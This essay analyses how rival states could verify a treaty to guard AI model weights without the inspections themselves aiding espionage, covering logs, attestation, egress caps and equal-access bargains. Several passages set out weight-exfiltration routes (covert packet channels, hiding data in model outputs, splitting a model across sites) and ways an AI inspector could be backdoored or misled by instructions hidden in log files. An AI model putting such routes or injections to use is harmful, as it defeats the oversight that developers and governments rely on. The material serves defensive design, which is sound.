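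If 1% of the lines in a developer's log are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks would detect this with 96% confidence, however long the log is. That is enough to catch a developer that regularly falsifies its log. But if a single false line out of 50,000 hides a theft, 300 checks have only a 0.6% chance of finding it.

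The code may be more useful after a theft than before one. If the weights turn up abroad, the inspectors can ask for the lines from the week the weights were probably stolen, and the developer cannot replace those lines without detection.

A hash only shows that the record hasn't changed since the developer hashed it. If an engineer never logged a copy, or wrote down the wrong name, the hash will still match the false record. Short entries are also easy to guess. If a line contains only an employee's name, a rival with a staff list of 5,000 people can hash every name and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each line before hashing it.

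### Checking which software is running

Attestation lets the hardware give signed evidence of what it is running. Suppose a treaty requires every server that handles the weights to run software that blocks copying unless two people approve. A check could work like this:

1. Both governments examine the software in advance and record its hash.
2. The inspector sends a server a new random number.
3. A security chip in the server hashes the software as it loads, adds the random number and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
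4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one.

The random number stops the developer from replaying an answer that the server gave last month. The inspector never logs in to the server and doesn't learn who the approvers are.

The rival still learns from the check exactly which version of the software the developer uses, so it can look for flaws in its own copy. The developer could reveal less by proving only that its software is one of, say, ten approved versions, but somebody would then have to examine all ten.

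The evidence can be trusted only if the chip's secret key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that anyone who extracted the key from a chip that reports its location could fake the location. They could fake a report about software in the same way. Scher and Thiergart also doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state, and in this case the inspected state has the best access to the chip.

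The approved software may have settings that allow exceptions, so the inspector also needs to know that no administrator has switched the rule off. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) offers a possible way to show this without revealing the settings. Model checking is a mathematical method for proving that a system obeys a rule in every situation it can reach. The paper combines it with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might publish the rule "no one can approve their own request" and prove that its secret system obeys it.

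The proof would apply to the developer's description of its system. If the real servers differ from that description, even a correct proof doesn't show that they are secure, so inspectors would still need attestation to confirm that the servers match the description.

### How long would the weights take to leave?

A cap on outgoing data is probably the easiest of these tools to understand. A device on the network boundary lets out only a fixed amount of data each second, so the time a thief needs to steal a model is its size divided by that rate. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes.

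| Limit on outgoing data | Time for two terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours |
| 12.5 gigabytes a second, the full speed of a 100-gigabit link | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

Cankaya and colleagues describe a 100-gigabit link as typical for the edge of a data centre. Without a cap, a link that fast gives defenders almost no time to react.

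The cap must let out enough data to serve customers. A token of text is about four bytes, so 100 kilobytes a second is enough for 25,000 tokens a second, or 500 people who each receive 50. But Cankaya and colleagues point out that online services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of packaging so that it appears on the customer's screen immediately. The same service then needs about five megabytes a second, at which rate a thief could copy out the model in less than five days. Adding the packaging outside the protected area would make the theft about 50 times slower without affecting customers.

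A thief could also shrink the model to a quarter of its size by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. This would cut the time needed to steal it from 231 days to 58. If ten data centres hold the same model and each has its own capped link, a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth of the smaller model from each and finish in six days. A treaty therefore needs to cap the combined rate for all the sites that hold a copy, not just the rate at each one.

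The thief also has to disguise the stolen data. Hiding one byte in each network packet, at a million packets a second, would leak a megabyte a second, which is enough to steal the model in 23 days. Cankaya and colleagues want the boundary device to overwrite the unused parts of each packet. They also want it to even out the timing of packets, because a thief can send a message by varying the pauses between them.

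The model's own answers are a better place to hide a message. AI chips do their calculations in slightly different orders, so the same question can produce slightly different answers, and a thief could hide the message in those differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes recording enough about each calculation for someone to repeat it exactly. The developer then can't blame chance if the repeated answer differs from the original.

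Scher and Thiergart favour a similar cap to limit training. They would connect, for example, 128 chips at full speed but give the group a very slow link to the outside. The group could then be used to answer questions, but not combined with other groups to train a large model. They think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the developer's code. The same cap could therefore help enforce promises both to guard the weights and to limit training.

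Limiting the rate of outgoing data would not stop an employee from carrying out a storage drive and would do very little to protect research ideas. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 20-kilobyte note explaining a new training method could be sent out in a fifth of a second. In a study published after its report on weights, RAND found that such insights are harder to protect because they are spread among many people and places, though it thought developers could still reduce the risk substantially.

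### Whose chips run the check?

The boundary device could itself become the best place in the building to spy from. In one arrangement that Cankaya and colleagues describe, the device sits where the data centre has already decrypted its traffic, so customers' questions and the model's answers pass through it in readable form. If the inspecting side had secretly altered the device, as American technicians reportedly altered UNSCOM's relay stations, that side could read all of these questions and answers.

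The two governments could agree on a chip and examine it together, but this may not be enough. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single method is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors or swap one piece of silicon inside the package for another, and no software update can repair either change.

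Their design tries to avoid needing a processor that both sides must trust. The inspectors receive only hashes of the traffic, sent as light through an optical fibre. A passive glass splitter gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the developer can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else was sent. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose them alone.

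If the inspectors later question a hash, the developer sends the original data to a separate, sealed computing facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspectors. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes a similar boundary, the "Glass Perimeter", with splitters that let both parties see what leaves the building. Its author expects the remaining work to be mostly engineering, but the project is at an early stage.

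Glass splitters solve the problem of a secret message in the inspectors' cable, but they don't show that there is no other cable. Somebody still has to watch the building, which again gives the inspectors a view inside the site. The developer also has to keep the original traffic for as long as the inspectors may ask about it. At an average of 100 megabytes a second, that is more than 3,000 terabytes a year of customers' conversations and other data, which a thief might want as much as the model.

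### How ready are the tools?

Three long reports have compared methods of verifying AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six layers of checks, each meant to work on its own. Three use hardware: features built into AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart had compared many of the same methods in 2024, and Harack and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined which kinds of agreement states could verify.

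| | Readiness | What it would take | Risk of espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baker and colleagues** | Methods that rely on people are readiest; states could probably get around the hardware until much more research is done | Trusted computing clusters, new sensors and perhaps replacement chips | Verification could expose sensitive information, so both sides must vet and restrict the devices |
| **Scher and Thiergart** | Most methods need years of research; one device that could be added to existing chips might take under two | Secure chips, and data centres that both sides trust | Current chips may not keep secrets from a capable state |
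| **Harack and colleagues** | States can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort | Special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre | Designs must work even where armies and spies use the same chips |

The reports agree that the technology is promising but mostly unfinished, and disagree more about what to do in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors' physical access can often replace the missing technology, which makes an early agreement more feasible. But for a treaty on guarding weights, this would bring back the human inspectors that the technology was supposed to replace. Interviews, which Baker and colleagues include among the most ready methods, have the same drawback.

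All three focus mainly on what a state is computing, not how well it guards its models, but Scher and Thiergart connect the two. They suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely monitored data centre, so that inspectors can be sure they are seeing every use of the model. Protecting the weights would then help a state prove that it was obeying other rules.

Researchers have made progress since, although much of what they propose has yet to be built. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their boundary device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. That estimate excludes the cost of defending the device against a hostile state or installing it in every data centre.

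The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) looks for tools that states could add quickly to existing data centres. The full working paper combines network taps with random checks of records the developer can no longer change, and runs the checks on computers with no outside connection. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they mature. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more confident about such proofs. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), they argue that the proofs could work for large training runs within about three years, but list 13 open problems to solve first.

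### Facts that a yes or no can't cover

Narrow checks work best for narrow promises. A device can confirm that two people approved copying the weights, but not that both were loyal. If a foreign intelligence service had recruited both, the device would still record two genuine approvals. Attestation could confirm that the software picks the second approver at random, but inspectors would still have to take the developer's word for how carefully it had vetted its staff.

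A check also cannot rule out flaws that nobody has thought of. If someone discovers a hole in the approved software the day after an inspection, all 1,000 servers will still correctly report that they are running that software. Attestation might make the discovery more valuable to a thief, who would know that the same attack works on every machine.

Cryptography may also save less work when the answer depends on something outside the computer, such as a person's judgement or a new measurement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites an earlier mathematical result that limits how efficiently anyone can verify a computation that relies on outside answers, even when nothing needs to be kept secret. For example, a developer can hash a record that an employee passed screening, but somebody still has to judge how good the screening was.

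### An inspector that forgets

AI systems might be able to make some of those judgements. The two governments could choose a model, test it together and record its hash. The developer would load it onto an isolated computer, and attestation would confirm that it is the agreed model. The model would then read the alarm rules, repair records and network settings and answer the treaty's questions. Afterwards, the developer would wipe the computer to erase everything the model had read, and could also keep the computer or destroy its drives. A human inspector could still remember what they had read after the developer confiscated their notes.

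*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system of this kind. An AI auditor works inside protected hardware, examines material that the other side cannot see and gives signed answers to true-or-false questions. The system limits the number of questions because someone with unlimited questions could piece together the hidden material. According to the paper, a session can leak at most about 80 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

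At 80 bits per session, a thief would need 200 billion sessions to extract the weights of a two-terabyte model. But 80 bits is enough to reveal smaller secrets. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can pick out one employee from 5,000, so a dishonest questioner could identify six people in a session. The treaty would therefore need to fix the questions in advance as well as limit their number.

Measuring leaks this way at least gives the two sides something to negotiate about. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but his article doesn't describe the tasks or give the results. He says this falls short of filterability for a whole monitoring system. He wants researchers to test what leaks when someone questions an AI inspector repeatedly and combines its verdicts with other information, as an intelligence service would.

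Erasing the model's memory doesn't make its verdict trustworthy. Whoever trained it could have made it approve any developer whose files contain a certain phrase. The developer could also try to trick an honestly trained model into approving it by hiding instructions in a log file. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* mentions researchers who used a similar method, a specially written email or web page, to make an AI assistant leak information.

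Models may also react to the secure environment in ways neither government expects. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) compared how much ten models disclosed when they received valid attestation that their environment was secure and when they were only told it was. With attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed 170% more, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed about 71% less. Newer models may behave differently, but the spread suggests the governments would have to test the exact model they planned to use and retest it after every update.

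False alarms could undo much of the secrecy. In a discussion of the institute's working paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a cheat would not need to avoid detection if it could hide among an AI inspector's mistakes. Suppose the model checks 10,000 records, one of which is a real violation, and wrongly flags 1% of the compliant ones. Someone then has to look through about 100 compliant records to find the violation. If that person works for the rival, the developer has shown those records to a foreign official, and the rival has a reason to prefer a model that raises more false alarms.

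## Is equal access fair when one side can exploit it better?

Two rivals that let each other inspect their AI developers would probably insist on the same number of visits, the same notice and the same access. New START gave the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each. But one side can gain more from the same rights. Russia made this complaint about Open Skies, because NATO countries could pool their pictures and it had no comparable partners. The imbalance could be larger under a treaty on securing model weights, because one side may have much more to lose.

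### Same rights, different risks

The state with the best models has the most worth stealing. A follower that steals the leader's weights gets the model without having to train it, which is especially valuable if the follower is short of chips. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the heads of top Chinese laboratories had spoken openly about their lack of computing power. The leader gains less from stealing a model weaker than its own. If the follower publishes its weights, as many Chinese developers do, the leader can download them.

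Two intelligence services could also make very different use of the same network diagram. One may have hundreds of experienced hackers and a recruiter who already knows some of the developer's engineers, while the other has neither.

A state that already has good spies usually learns less from inspectors, so equal access can help the side with weaker intelligence more. But inspectors can also help that state by confirming what its spies have reported. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how the Soviet Union got the design of the American plutonium bomb from two separate spies. The Soviet project's leaders had reason to expect execution if their first test failed, and the second copy of the design reassured them that the first was not FBI disinformation.

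The two sides may also repair flaws at different speeds. If the leader can fix eight of ten flaws before the inspectors report them and the follower can fix only four, the same deadline leaves the leader with two open flaws and the follower with six.

### When equal access hurts one side

An example with invented numbers illustrates these differences. The leader would lose 100 points if the follower stole its best model, and the follower would lose 40 if the leader stole the follower's model. Without inspections, the follower has a 10% chance of stealing the leader's model in a year, and the leader has a 15% chance of stealing the follower's because it has better spies.

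The two states then agree to four visits a year each, with a full report straight after each one. The chance of theft rises to 20% on both sides, even after counting the flaws the visits help fix. Each state also gains 6 points from knowing how well its rival guards its models.

For the leader, the extra ten percentage points of risk cost 10 points, so it ends up 4 points worse off. For the follower, the extra five percentage points cost only 2 points, so it ends up 4 points better off. Changing the number of visits, their depth or the timing of the reports can make the agreement worthwhile for both:

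| Arrangement | Chance of theft: leader, follower | Value of assurance: leader, follower | Net result: leader, follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four visits each, immediate reports | 20%, 20% | 6, 6 | −4, +4 |
| Two visits to the leader, four to the follower | 15%, 20% | 6, 4 | +1, +2 |
| Four visits each, but less access | 14%, 18% | 5, 5 | +1, +3.8 |
| Four visits each, reports after repairs | 13%, 17% | 5, 5 | +2, +4.2 |

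The table leaves out the gains from theft. If the leader's weights were worth 50 points to the follower, immediate reports would bring the follower another 5 points on average, while reports after repairs would bring only 1.5. The follower would prefer immediate reports, even though it also does well under the other arrangements. Its negotiators could defend this preference honestly, since quick and detailed reports also provide better proof.

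Real governments would not know these numbers, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own exposure to get easier terms. The result also depends heavily on how large the lead is. If the leader's model were worth 60 points instead of 100, the leader would lose nothing from equal access with immediate reports.

### How far behind is the follower?

Researchers usually measure the lead in months, by testing a new model and finding when a leading model first performed as well. Most of these studies compare closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are mostly American and the best open ones mostly Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the gap between the two countries.

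Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap for one Chinese model it tested in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that were true of Epoch's index, the actual gap would be almost eight months.

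Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched the hacking ability of an American model from February.

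Researchers disagree about how far behind its successor, GLM-5.3, is. The American government agency that oversees CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it further behind.

All of these estimates suggest a lead of months, not years. But a model that a developer is still testing in secret may be further ahead than any the researchers could compare, and it may be the one a thief wants. Some Chinese models are also no longer open. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* in November 2026 that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without the weights.

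The same article describes a Chinese government plan to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure and perhaps to restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models. If China keeps its best models at home, it will have more to lose from an inspection. This would make equal access fairer but could also make China less willing to agree to it.

The length of a lead in months is also a poor measure of its value in points. Six months may matter little if the follower always catches up, but a great deal if the leader is about to build systems that can improve themselves. And the tests don't measure the skill of either country's spies.

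### From a known flaw to a working attack

An inspection report that describes a flaw helps a thief, but someone still has to turn the flaw into a working attack. This used to take scarce expertise, so a state with few good hackers might not have been able to use everything it learned, but AI may be removing that limit.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with the web browser Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes code changes before the update reaches users, so a hacker can study a fix and work out the flaw it repairs. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published changes, and it built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks could read files on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page.

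*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of attempts, so knowing how a flaw was fixed does not always enable an attacker to break in.

Closed models can also turn software patches into working attacks. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model built eight from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish that source code.

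The two governments' institutes tested the same step in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave each model a vulnerable piece of Chrome's software and its fix, then asked for the most powerful attack it could build. The best models took full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, did so in none.

Two months later, the gap looked much smaller in a different test. The Straits Times article cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. But when the security firm Irregular simulated longer break-ins, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. The follower may have nearly caught up at exploiting a single flaw but still be well behind at carrying out a complete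 operation.

Results depend heavily on the choice of test. In November, the Israeli firm A Security found that two Chinese open models matched or beat five American ones at spotting flaws planted in websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The American models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic.

None of these tests involved stealing weights from a real AI developer. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, while a thief breaking into a developer would face both defenders and penalties. An inspector's notes could help the thief with these problems by showing which alarms to avoid. The tests may therefore understate what a spy service could do with a good model and a detailed report.

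Cheap, capable open models narrow the gap in hacking ability between rivals, because even a state with few hackers can download one. They also make a leaked report more dangerous to both sides, since criminals and third countries can use the same models to exploit it.

### Why each side suspects the other

American officials mainly fear losing their lead. President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share it with China, according to VOA. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers saw a "winner-takes-all race". In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. It did not accuse Beijing of approving this. Guarding model weights better would not stop distillation,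 so an inspection treaty would leave part of the American complaint unresolved.

Another American fear is that China will present itself as the weaker party to get better terms. The same article cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its talks on hacking with the Obama administration. Washington came to believe that both agreements had put American companies at a disadvantage.

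Chinese officials have the opposite worry, that the United States wants an agreement in order to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said they naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". At the Geneva talks in 2024, according to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls on chips.

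Some former American officials have given Beijing more reason for suspicion. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July that Washington should keep talking to China about AI because talks show where China is going and how. Without talks, she said, the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

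Chu was defending a dialogue to an American audience and did not describe government policy. But if conversations between diplomats can reveal vulnerabilities, visits to data centres would reveal many more. A Chinese official with nothing to hide could still quote her as a reason to refuse inspectors.

### Which remedies could make access fairer?

**Unequal quotas** deal with the imbalance most directly. In the example, halving the visits to the leader makes both sides better off. But China would have to let in twice as many American inspectors as it could send, which would look much like the trap its officials expect. A neutral formula might not help, because if visits were based on the number of large data centres, the country with more of them, probably the leader, would have to accept more inspectors.

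The leading country could offer something in return, such as easier access to chips. This would address China's main complaint, but it would also help China catch up. American opponents of the treaty could then say that the United States had given up its lead in exchange for inspections.

**Alternating inspections** would let each side see how the other behaved before opening another site. The follower could open a site first because it has less to lose. If the leader suspected misuse after the first of the follower's four visits, it could stop there and avoid the risk from the other three. But a thief may wait a year before using what an inspector learned, and all the visits may be over by then. Taking turns also doesn't fix the original imbalance, because each side still gets four visits and one side can exploit them better.

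**Repair before release** keeps the rights equal and reduces the harm, so it is probably the easiest remedy for both governments to defend. It becomes more useful as AI gets better at hacking, because better tools can do much less with a flaw that the developer has already fixed. If new AI tools raised the leader's risk of theft under immediate reports from 20% to 30%, the leader would be 14 points worse off instead of 4.

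The treaty would have to count only repairs the developer has installed, not those a software maker has merely published, because in the Firefox experiment the model learned where to look from the published repair. The two sides could also set a separate delay for each type of flaw, so that the slower side doesn't have to reveal many unrepaired flaws.

Staff lists and building layouts would still need limits on access, because repairs cannot help with those.

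Finally, the two states could **start with low-value sites**. If the leader would lose only 10 points from a theft, the extra ten percentage points of risk would add only 1 point to its expected loss. Data centres that run models with published weights might be suitable, because nobody needs to steal those models. The proof would be worth little too, but the visits would give both governments their first real evidence of how much inspectors learn. However, a developer may use the same alarms, suppliers and guards at its most valuable sites, so a visit could also reveal how those sites are protected. A site built for the exercise would be safer.

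Daley also wants rivals to test verification methods together before their positions harden. He points to a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used to monitor the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI moves too fast for such a long effort, so he suggests short rounds of testing that could begin with each country working separately or with unofficial experts. These tests could help the two sides agree on how much a visit raises the risk of theft, which they would most need to know and currently have to guess.

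### Would a leader accept any of this?

A leader that expects to win a lasting advantage has little reason to accept any inspection. Daley makes this point about agreements to declare large training runs. A follower may welcome the warning, but the leader gives up surprise. He thinks a bargain is more plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, said China was close enough to believe it could catch up. A follower that believes this may also be reluctant to accept terms that treat it as permanently behind.

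The leader has one strong reason to care about the follower's security. If the follower is six months behind, its models will soon be able to do what the leader's most dangerous models can do today. Criminals could then steal a model with those abilities from whichever country guards its models less well. But inspecting the follower's security achieves nothing if its developers publish the weights. The leader would therefore want the follower to promise not to publish its most dangerous models. China's draft export rules suggest that Beijing may be moving toward such a restriction for its own reasons.

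A leader would most likely accept the remedies of low-value sites and repair before release, because neither requires it to trust the follower with much. It might prefer a smaller quota, but would struggle to get the follower to agree.

### Does fear of retaliation protect the leader?

With inspectors in each other's country, both sides could answer misuse in kind, but the threat of doing so works best when they have similar things to lose. A leader's threat to steal the follower's weaker model would not deter the follower much, and would not deter it at all if the model's weights were already public. The leader would have to retaliate in some other way, such as through trade. Daley suggests graduated penalties for breaking an AI agreement, including tougher inspections and the loss of access to each other's markets.

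The penalties would have to be severe. If the leader's weights are worth 50 points to the follower and a thief has a 30% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed about 167 points to deter theft. Losing the treaty would not be nearly enough, because even at 4.2 points a year, the follower's best result in the table, the losses would take about 40 years to add up to that much.

The risk of discovery did not stop the Americans who reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States and could not retaliate in kind, so a reciprocal treaty might have restrained the Americans more. But a government that believes one stolen model could decide the AI race may not care much about future inspections, in which case fear of retaliation would deter it least when the leader's model weights were most valuable.
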